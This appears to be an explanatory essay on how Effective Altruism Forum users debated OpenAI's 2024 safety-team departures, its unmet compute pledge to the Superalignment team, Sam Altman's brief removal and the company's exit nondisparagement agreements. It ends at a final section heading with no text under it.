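# The Effective Altruism Forum on OpenAI's 2024 safety departures and nondisparagement agreements

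## The Forum, OpenAI and the events of May 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They had jointly led its Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. The same week Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that the company had departing staff sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about these events from May to August. They were hardly neutral, since a funder close to their movement had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and taken a seat on its board, and two people with ties to the movement had helped to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

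### Effective altruism, the Forum and 80,000 Hours

Effective altruism (EA) is a research field and social movement. Its followers try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good, and then to act on the answer. They favour large, neglected problems, which has led them to causes as varied as low-cost, life-saving health programmes, the welfare of caged hens and the risks of advanced AI. More than 11,000 people have pledged a tenth of their income to high-impact charities, according to the movement's introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*.

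The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, supports the Forum. According to the EA Forum's entry on itself, the site opened in 2014 with posts carried over from an older group blog, and a dedicated team relaunched it on new software in 2018.

Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Votes from users with more karma can count for more. According to the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page, an ordinary click is worth one point from a new user and two from a user with 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, which is worth one point from a new user, six from someone with 1,000 karma, ten from someone with 25,000, and sixteen at the top of the scale. A comment with a score of ten might therefore have votes from ten new users or a single strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma.

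Forum users have argued about whether votes should be weighted by karma. In an April 2025 *Poll* on the weighting, Toby Tremlett responded to a worry about groupthink by arguing that people with high karma mostly have good taste in content and that their heavier votes help keep moderation sustainable. Either way, karma is a poor measure of how many people agreed with a comment, because a high score shows that voters, especially established ones, rewarded it, but not how many did.

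80,000 Hours is a careers charity that two Oxford students started in 2011. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life (40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours). It publishes career guides and a podcast, advises people one to one, and runs a job board of roles that let people work on pressing problems or build the skills to do so later. It has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016. Over 3,000 people have told the charity that they changed their career plans significantly because of 80,000 Hours. It considers itself part of the effective altruism community. Until April 2025 it also belonged to Effective Ventures, the legal entity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, so in 2024 sister organisations ran the job board and the Forum. Its biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, which made the OpenAI grant and was still called Open Philanthropy in 2024.

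### A nonprofit board over a profit-seeking company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. By its own later account, it raised $137 million in cash that way. In 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion, which was more than donors would supply, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

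OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could share in the profits up to a cap, and any profit above it was to go to the nonprofit. The for-profit first raised a little over $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft, according to OpenAI's (2024) proposal to replace the arrangement.

This was still the structure in May 2024. The nonprofit's board was formally in charge. It could dismiss the chief executive, and its duty was to the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, not to shareholders. Most directors were independent, and the independent ones held no equity. But the company ran on investors' money, and its employees held a stake in its growth, so a board that used its powers against the business would give many people reasons to resist. OpenAI has since changed the structure. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new one, announced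 on 28 October 2025, in which the business is a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it and appoints its directors.

### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years in March 2017, before the for-profit company existed. If OpenAI received all of it, the grant made up more than a fifth of the cash donations OpenAI later reported. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

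Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for its grant to OpenAI "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", though it thought general support for OpenAI was probably good too. It reasoned that AI powerful enough to transform society might arrive sooner than expected, within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably matter a great deal and would have far more influence over events than groups that only study the risks. A funder worried about those risks should therefore want to be close to OpenAI early. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for more alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

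Open Philanthropy seems to have had considerable trust in the people it was funding. It said OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us". It had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI as broadly as possible, because some breakthroughs might be safer if kept tightly controlled, but by 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement. It expected that new ones might arise, and before any renewal it planned to ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was at least pushing it that way.

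Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Christiano also left, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board gave him some influence, as he was one of only four directors the company listed in early 2018, alongside Altman, Sutskever and the co-founder Greg Brockman.

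### The Superalignment team and the failed removal of Altman

Karnofsky was no longer a director when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. The team was meant to solve a problem with how developers steer today's models, which is largely by having people judge the models' answers and training the models on those judgments. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they will not reliably be able to do that with systems much smarter than they are.

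OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a very large scale to do much of the alignment work. The plan involved using AI to help people evaluate tasks too hard for them to check alone, and automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI gave the project four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Superalignment focused on systems that did not exist yet, while other teams worked on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT.

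Four months later the board tried to remove Altman. Three of its six members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and McCauley was on the British board of Effective Ventures.

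On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, quit in response. According to Good Morning America, nearly all of the roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, and Altman got his job back four days after the firing. Sutskever, who had sided with the board, apologised for his part in it. He, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and OpenAI named Bret Taylor and Larry Summers as the other members of the new board.

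Some investors blamed effective altruism for Altman's removal. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, wrote of the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" (Fortune, 2023). This explanation is at best partial, since only two of the four directors who removed Altman had ties to effective altruism, and one of the other two was OpenAI's chief scientist.

It is also not clear that the dispute was about safety. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to look into it, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not driven it. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the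 board on the day the summary was published.

The review deserves some caution, because the directors who commissioned it had joined the board as part of Altman's return, and OpenAI released only a summary. Still, the review did not simply vindicate Altman, since WilmerHale also found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately. Goldman and Kahn (2024) wrote in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that safety had nonetheless been a point of contention among board members. The two accounts can both be right, because directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them have a kind of safety problem, even if no particular product caused the dispute.

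### What Forum users thought in March 2024

On the day that summary came out, Siebe (2024) asked on the Forum, in *What should the EA/AI safety community change*, what the movement should learn from Altman's conduct and whether its strategy should change. Siebe assumed that Altman was showing "his true colors", both in the fight with the board and in his reported ambition to raise enormous sums for chip-making. Only six people wrote in the thread, so it is a small sample of opinion, but it is useful because they wrote two months before the resignations, without the benefit of hindsight.

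The highest-scoring answer, at 28 karma, came from a user named Jason, who claimed no inside knowledge and was tentative about some of the points. Jason argued that money, power and fame corrupt people, and that a plan that works only if one person or a small circle resists them "rests on awfully shaky ground". In Jason's view, people in effective altruism too readily assumed that one of their own would resist. It is hard to judge how well someone will resist from a short track record, and most institutions give extraordinary trust only after decades. Jason also pointed to the interests of those around Altman. Microsoft wanted profit, and the employees who helped bring him back probably stood to gain from working for whoever was winning.

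Jason also had in mind the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and was later convicted of fraud. Jason advised working out, before backing a project, what would happen if the central person went wrong, and conceded that stronger protection is difficult for anyone trying to get things done quickly.

Siebe asked whether effective altruists had really trusted Altman. As evidence that they had, Jason pointed to the 2017 grant and to the 80,000 Hours job board, which as of 2021 was still promoting OpenAI jobs unrelated to safety. Siebe thought the grant was a special case because it had bought a board seat, but agreed that the job listings were odd. He suspected that there had been plenty of scepticism about OpenAI, "but maybe less so at the top".

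Ben West argued against drawing any new lesson. He asked which beliefs events had falsified, since Jason's points sounded to him like things people would have agreed with in 2015. West quoted a 2017 post whose author had talked to many people concerned about AI risk and found nobody willing to say, as their own view, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. Safety-minded researchers such as Christiano and Dario Amodei had since left, but West was unsure that they had been mistaken about what they were joining. It seemed to West more that people had known OpenAI's priorities differed from their own and had still thought it "net positive to work there". West was not certain that any of them had changed their minds, and invited correction from people who knew more.

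Jason largely accepted the history, suspected that most effective altruists would have agreed with the general points in 2015, and asked how much weight they had given those points. OpenAI had set out to be open but became much more like an ordinary company, which Jason considered more dangerous. Most of OpenAI's money came from outside the movement, so the movement perhaps could have done little about this change except be warier of encouraging people to work there.

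West's evidence is good, but it covers only the doubts people shared among themselves. In the same year as the post West quoted, Open Philanthropy was calling OpenAI's leaders value-aligned and paying to join them. That fits Siebe's guess about the top of the movement fairly well. It also means that West and Jason mostly did not contradict each other. People can know that a company's aims differ from theirs, take jobs there anyway as a calculated bet, and still underestimate how quickly the odds will shift once large sums are involved. Neither West nor Jason tried to quantify that bet.

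In the same thread, a user named Nick K. asked whether WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct had not mandated removal implied that the firing was unjustified. Jason thought it did not. He argued that the lawyers had surely chosen the word "mandate" with care, and that because boards have such wide discretion over chief executives, the phrase "says very little indeed".

### May to August 2024

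Some safety staff had already gone by the time the team's leaders resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April and William Saunders earlier in the year, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information, according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*. The events that Forum users then argued over came in this order:

- 14–15 May: Sutskever and then Leike announce their resignations, on the dates in Newsio's *OpenAI former safety leader Jan Leike joins rival AI startup Anthropic* (2024).
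- 17 May: News breaks that OpenAI has dissolved the Superalignment team, as Goldman and Kahn note.
- 17 May: Vox publishes the report by Piper on the exit agreements.
- 18 May: Altman apologises and says that OpenAI is changing its exit documents.
- 28 May: Leike announces a move to Anthropic, covered in Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024).
- 4 June: The "Right to Warn" group goes public, the subject of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.
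- 3 July to August: Forum users dispute whether 80,000 Hours should keep listing OpenAI jobs.

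## What commenters concluded about OpenAI from the departures

### What the exits revealed

In the Forum thread on Sutskever's exit, one user asked how many safety-focused people had left since the November board fight and counted seven. Another posted the same seven names from a list by the journalist Shakeel Hashim: Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov and Cullen O'Keefe. One commenter called the losses "a big deal" because many of the people who could have raised concerns "when things really heat up" were gone.

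Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, supports the count of departures, finding that OpenAI had lost at least six safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike. But the count includes people who resigned for different reasons and at least one, Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired, so it is a better measure of what the company lost than of what the people who left thought.

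In his farewell message, quoted by Fortune, Sutskever said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Users disagreed about the message. One doubted that readers could learn much from such messages, since people who resign have reasons to be nice about each other. Another replied that Sutskever could have said something else nice or left out safety, and asked whether readers were meant to think he was lying. One commenter suggested that "confident" might mean a 95 per cent chance of safe AGI and a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

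Sutskever's later testimony supports the doubters. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo before Altman's firing that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought they should dismiss Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He may have grown more hopeful between the memo and the farewell, since he had supported Altman's return. He also had a financial reason to be tactful, because he held a stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. Either way, his warm farewell was weak evidence about OpenAI's safety, because he had tried to remove Altman six months earlier.

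Sutskever did not necessarily leave in protest. According to Calcalist, he said under oath that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Kahn's sources said that after Altman's return, Sutskever never came back to work and played no part in running the Superalignment team. If they are right, OpenAI had lost him as a safety leader in November 2023, and the announcement in May mostly made it official.

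Leike's exit was more informative because he explained it. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research. But he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, until they reached "a breaking point" (quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). In the same series of posts, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

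Kokotajlo talked more about trust than about resources. He told Vox that he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but had gradually lost trust in its leaders. He later told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his doubts predated the board fight but that the removal of safety-focused directors "sealed the deal". He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over publication.

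These explanations changed some minds on the Forum. One user admitted that until that week they had trusted OpenAI "to an unreasonable degree" and expected it to share the gains from AGI out of pure altruism. In a thread collecting articles on the departures, another user argued that even if somebody works out how to align very capable AI, the method might carry an "alignment tax", meaning that it slows development or makes the product less profitable. A company that fears losing its lead to a less scrupulous rival might choose not to use it. This user had seen OpenAI's large, well-resourced alignment team as at least some sign that the company cared enough to accept the tax, and saw the gutting of the team as a sign that it did not.

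This worry applies mainly to safety methods that cost a lot and bring no commercial benefit, since companies have an obvious motive to adopt methods that also improve their products. Goldman notes that some of the best ways of stopping today's chatbots from writing malware or abuse came from researchers working on AGI safety. The nearest thing to a test of the costly kind at OpenAI in 2024 was whether the company would give the team the computing power it had promised.

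### The promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. On 22 May 2024, Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund and Linch of the grant-maker EA Funds recorded a conversation, later posted on the Forum, in which they tried to work out what the promise meant. Their introduction described Chen as "approximately an apologist for OpenAI". Linch took a harder line. Neither had inside information.

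Linch took compute to mean physical chips, so the team could use a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023 throughout the four years. Chen had imagined a fixed number of calculations, which OpenAI would provide in equal parts, 5 per cent a year. Linch also pointed out that OpenAI could keep its promise most cheaply by delivering the compute at the end, because the price of computing keeps falling.

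The differences are large. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubles it every year.

| Year | OpenAI's capacity | A fifth of the 2023 chips, reserved throughout | A fixed total, spread evenly | Delivery left to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 0 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 0 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 80 (10%) |

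Even if OpenAI reserves the chips from the start, the team's share falls from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent over the four years. Of the company's 1,500 units in that period, the team gets 80 (about 5 per cent) on Linch's reading and 20 (just over 1 per cent) on Chen's. If the price of a unit also halves every year, supplying all 80 units in the last year costs OpenAI roughly a quarter as much as supplying 20 a year. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the team far less than the headline 20 per cent.

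Linch, the critic, nonetheless thought OpenAI had not broken the explicit wording of its promise, but that most of the public, and presumably the team itself, had understood it more generously. Chen called it perhaps one of the clear broken promises, though he could imagine managers who sincerely meant to deliver the rest in a later year. He also pointed out that the people OpenAI had made the promise to left within about a year.

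The day before Linch and Chen's exchange, Kahn had reported that the team never got anything close to the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They told him that it got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One source listed much the same possibilities as Linch and Chen, including 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

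Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Saunders (2024), who had worked on the team, later told the Senate under his own name that its leaders and many of its most important researchers quit after "struggling to get the resources they needed". Kahn's sources disagreed mainly about timing. Five said that the problems got worse after the board fight, while another said they had plagued the team from the beginning. The refusals look worse for OpenAI than the missing 20 per cent, because the company still had three years to deliver the total. If it intended to do so, it had little reason to keep turning down requests from a team so far below its allowance.

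That summer Senator Brian Schatz (2024) and four colleagues asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold it, as NDTV reported. He added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company. That claim is hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which OpenAI made the promise while launching one particular team. The broader scope also makes the promise very difficult to check, because work on ChatGPT's everyday safeguards could count towards it.

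### Bad politics or safetywashing

Linch did not think the departures changed much for the world, because the people who left could get little done at OpenAI anyway. It was less clear what the departures implied about the company. In Linch's best case, Sutskever and Leike "weren't very good at politics", while Altman, Brockman and the other leaders really cared about safety and would work with someone more skilled. Linch thought that person might be John Schulman, a co-founder who was taking over some of the work. In the worst case, most of the safety work had been safetywashing, which made OpenAI look responsible but did little to reduce the risks, and nobody in charge of it would get much done.

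The best case for OpenAI has some merit. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's computing power. But this does not excuse OpenAI very much, because the team would not have needed someone skilled at internal politics to get that computing power if the company had treated its pledge as binding. The hope about Schulman did not last either, and by late August he was on Goldman's list of people who had left.

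OpenAI's leaders probably valued the safety team's research somewhat but valued products more, so the team lost whenever the two competed for chips. The harshest reading, that the team was only for show, goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI employed about 25 people on it and let them publish.

Chen saw two groups who each felt they were doing their best, and he was sad that an at least somewhat good-faith effort to work together had ended in a visible split. He and Linch also disagreed more generally about companies. Chen thought that startups get things done far better than governments or academics, and that donations could never have paid for AGI. Linch granted that OpenAI did a fair number of reasonable things for a company in its position, but blamed it for getting into that position: "If you can't do something morally, then don't do it at all." Chen's view makes a broken promise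 about computing a management failure, while Linch's makes it the predictable result of building AGI for profit.

### Should the movement treat Altman as another Bankman-Fried?

In the same week, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, compared Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruists had spent thousands of hours asking how they could spot the next unprincipled leader, and Miller thought it was now time to do so. He cited the board fight, the collapse of the Superalignment team, the exit agreements, the use of copyrighted material in training, and a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's. He thought the evidence against Altman was at least as compelling as the evidence against Bankman-Fried had been before FTX collapsed.

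Miller wanted to morally stigmatise the whole AI industry. He conceded that stigma "doesn't do nuance well" and requires dividing the world into bad actors and everyone else, but he saw no other practical way to slow the technology down. He argued that politely asking OpenAI to pause would work about as well as asking a giant meat company to slow down its chicken production until it found kinder methods. Since Altman had made himself so easy to stigmatise, he said, campaigners "might as well capitalize on that".

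A user whom Miller addressed as Scott called this over-learning from FTX. Altman seemed to him like a cut-throat businessman with some shady practices, much like Bill Gates or Elon Musk. Scott would not trust any of them to decide the fate of the world alone, but he thought people could make deals with them if they allowed for the risk of betrayal. In his view, turning to politics would not avoid this problem, because politicians can be shady too. He wanted effective altruists to keep their distance from Altman, describe his good and bad qualities honestly when asked, offer advice that would not hurt his business too much, and pursue several strategies at once. Scott thought a real chance to replace Altman was far off, but if one came, they should compare him with the alternatives and perhaps take it.

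Other commenters held intermediate views. A user named Manuel worried that open conflict would lead the industry to cut ties with safety researchers, which would bring about the outcome Miller feared. Linch agreed with Scott that nobody could avoid dealing with Altman entirely, but considered Altman substantially less trustworthy than the average tech CEO and expected the private evidence to make him look worse as it came out. A user named Neel did not see why Altman's scandals should count against Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which had nothing to do with them. Miller replied that any company still pursuing AGI was no more ethical than OpenAI.

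That answer shows the weakness of Miller's argument. If every company building AGI deserves stigma because alignment research lags behind, Altman's character is only a convenient way to promote the policy, not a reason for it. The comparison with Bankman-Fried is also strained, since he stole his customers' money and the complaints about Altman were mostly about candour and broken commitments. A user in another thread made a more useful distinction, which was that the movement had received money from Bankman-Fried but had given money and people to OpenAI, and that the time to investigate someone is before giving them money. On that view, the movement should examine its own conduct more closely over OpenAI than over FTX.

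Scott's advice has held up better, but given his own premise, he should have demanded more. If Altman helps the safety cause only when it does not interfere with business too much, his promises are unreliable whenever keeping them becomes expensive, which is roughly what happened with the chips promised to the Superalignment team. Dealing with such a person requires terms that outsiders can check. Scott was right that Altman was unlikely to be removed soon. One user in the thread thought OpenAI was a few more scandals away from collapse, but two years later Altman was still running it and the company was heading for a stock market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars.

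Linch's forecast also did well. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in the Musk case that Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of dishonesty, but the two colleagues' accounts are not independent. Sutskever said in his deposition that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and that he had passed on some of her claims without checking them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Kahn's sources also named Murati among those involved in refusing the safety team's requests for chips, which makes it harder to blame Altman alone for the team's treatment.

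Altman testified that he is honest and trustworthy, and argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). The jury sided with him and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)). The verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his colleagues, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Sutskever's deposition also gives some support to Scott's view. He said that, with very few exceptions, whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at wielding power, and that choosing among such people will be "like choosing between different politicians".

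### OpenAI's safety work after May 2024

The departures continued over the summer. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. He did not think those who left had coordinated it: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

The estimate that nearly half of this specialised group left within months comes from a critic who had himself left in April and could not speak for everyone's reasons. He acknowledged that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had also set up a committee to advise on safety decisions and put Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, on its board. Still, a loss that large supports the Forum users who thought in May that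 something was wrong beyond one team's quarrel with management.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving while the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had that month disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI maintained that the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Mergers like this are hard to judge from outside. Safety researchers may have more influence when they work beside the people building the models, but may find it harder to object when they report to the same boss. OpenAI had also folded the Superalignment team's work into its wider research in 2024, and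 many of the team's researchers left.

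## How the nondisparagement agreements worked and whether they would hold

### From the joining papers to the exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), a claim on its future profits rather than ordinary shares, and many employees got more from their units than from their salaries. Staff tended to assume that vested units were theirs for good. But there was no open market for the units, so holders who wanted to sell had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that OpenAI ran under its own rules.

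A clause in OpenAI's joining papers gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release. If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel their units, including the vested ones. In a general release, a departing employee normally gives up the right to sue over anything that happened during the job. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given the clause much thought.

The release that OpenAI gave leavers went much further, adding a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information. A nondisclosure clause barred leavers from revealing the terms, so they could not explain their silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 post on LessWrong, a discussion site that overlaps with the Forum, quoted a further clause that made anyone who broke these promises liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". That liability could in principle have bankrupted someone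 for publishing one critical blog post.

On 22 May Vox published a second report by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which described how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases OpenAI gave people seven days to sign the exit papers, although the joining papers allowed 60. When one leaver asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another refused to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his equity units and told him instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers.

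The second threat was nearly as strong as the first, because units are worth little to someone with a mortgage if they can't sell them. It also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. The incorporation papers of the company that held the units gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell, and let it reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed. Former staff can remain dependent on the company for a long time. In July 2026 a former researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" his vested but locked-up equity, which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

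### What Kokotajlo gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody who had refused before him. After a LessWrong user called simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work should compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity at stake was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

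One user asked whether this was worth it if Kokotajlo would otherwise have given the extra money to good causes. Another was confident that it was, arguing that signing a secret promise of silence should disqualify someone from leading AI safety or policy work, which Kokotajlo had a good chance of doing. A third user replied that ordinary nondisclosure agreements are harmless, having signed several with OpenAI, including one just to attend an event. This user objected to secret nondisparagement agreements for people in jobs where others might take their silence about a company as approval. That distinction seems right, because a nondisparagement agreement allows praise of a company but forbids calling it reckless, which someone who has only promised to keep technical secrets can still do.

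Kokotajlo did not lose the money in the end. According to simeon_c, Piper's reporting pushed OpenAI to give his vested units back.

### The contract-law argument

Forum users, few of them lawyers, began analysing the agreements before seeing the full contracts. The most detailed analysis, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, was by a lawyer who relied on press reports and was not licensed in California or Delaware, the states whose law seemed most likely to apply. These analyses were all informed guesswork, as the lawyer acknowledged.

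The lawyer thought the agreement was "completely unenforceable, with two caveats". Contract law does not generally allow one side to surprise the other with new terms, and it requires each side to give something in return for what it gets. An employer can often change the terms of a job partway through because it could otherwise dismiss the employee, so continued employment counts as something given in return. But departing employees already had a right to their vested units, so by letting them keep the units, OpenAI gave them nothing new in exchange for a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Their joining papers had not warned them about that promise either, because a general release does not normally include one.

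The first caveat was that the employment contract might define "general release" unusually. Courts presume that people have read what they sign, and the lawyer doubted that OpenAI's staff could argue that they had been too weak to negotiate. The second was that OpenAI might have offered something extra in return, such as a promise not to disparage the employee, which the lawyer called "the trick I would use to make it enforceable". The two sides' promises do not have to be of equal value, so even a small one might be enough.

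Documents that came out later weaken both caveats. The clause Piper published from the joining papers described a release of "claims against the Partnership and the other Partners" up to the date of departure, which is the ordinary meaning of a release. Vox also found that the agreement offered leavers no sweetener, only the equity they had already earned. A few senior people probably did have mutual agreements, and the second caveat would apply to them. The argument also has a gap that the lawyer could not have known about. Even if it is right that leavers keep their units, they do not obviously have a right to take part in a tender offer.

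A commenter in another Forum thread thought departing employees could satisfy the clause by having their own lawyer draft a plain general release that met the requirement in the joining papers, then signing it and delivering it to OpenAI. The commenter thought either signing OpenAI's version or sending nothing would be a mistake, the latter because the 60 days would run out. A LessWrong user, also not a lawyer, reached a similar conclusion. The user argued that if OpenAI could put whatever it liked into the release, employees had only ever kept their units for as long as OpenAI allowed, which a court might well find unconscionable. If it could not, it had no power to demand silence, though it could still trick people into promising it.

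Even a sound argument about how a court would probably rule would not have been much comfort to someone who had seven days to decide and would lose millions if the court ruled otherwise. The lawyer also warned that people who had already signed "might be screwed".

### Statutes and legal costs

Forum users also looked for laws that might override the agreements. One pointed to section 12964.5 of California's Government Code, which protects employees who disclose conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. The user thought this would definitely cover harassment and probably copyright violations, but not a complaint that OpenAI's research was unsafe, unless the speaker believed the danger was bad enough to be criminal.

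The other suggestion was 372 NLRB No. 58, a decision of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. It invalidates separation agreements that forbid criticism of the employer or discussion of the agreement's own terms. But the board was protecting collective bargaining, and a researcher who warns the public about future AI systems is not obviously bargaining over working conditions. The user who raised the decision thought it might not apply here.

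If the law favored the leavers but was uncertain, paying for legal help might be useful. Under the lawyer's post, one user guessed that an opinion from a Californian employment lawyer would cost in the low thousands of dollars. Another asked why former OpenAI staff needed charity, since they could afford lawyers and firms had probably already approached them. Someone replied that the public would benefit too. Many people had presumably signed and did not want a fight, they said, and a free, public argument that the contracts were void might make them more willing to talk.

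A bolder proposal was to promise to pay the legal fees of former employees who broke their agreements. One commenter answered that damages might be a bigger risk than fees, since they could exceed everything the person owned. The same commenter had no great moral objection to supporting such people, but warned that anyone who promised the money beforehand might be liable for inducing a breach of contract. The commenter thought that helping afterwards, through a carefully written trust, would probably be fine. But help that nobody can promise in advance does little to reassure someone deciding whether to speak. Paying for a public legal opinion was the better idea, because it was cheap, carried less risk and could help every former employee at once.

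### Did the agreements really keep people quiet?

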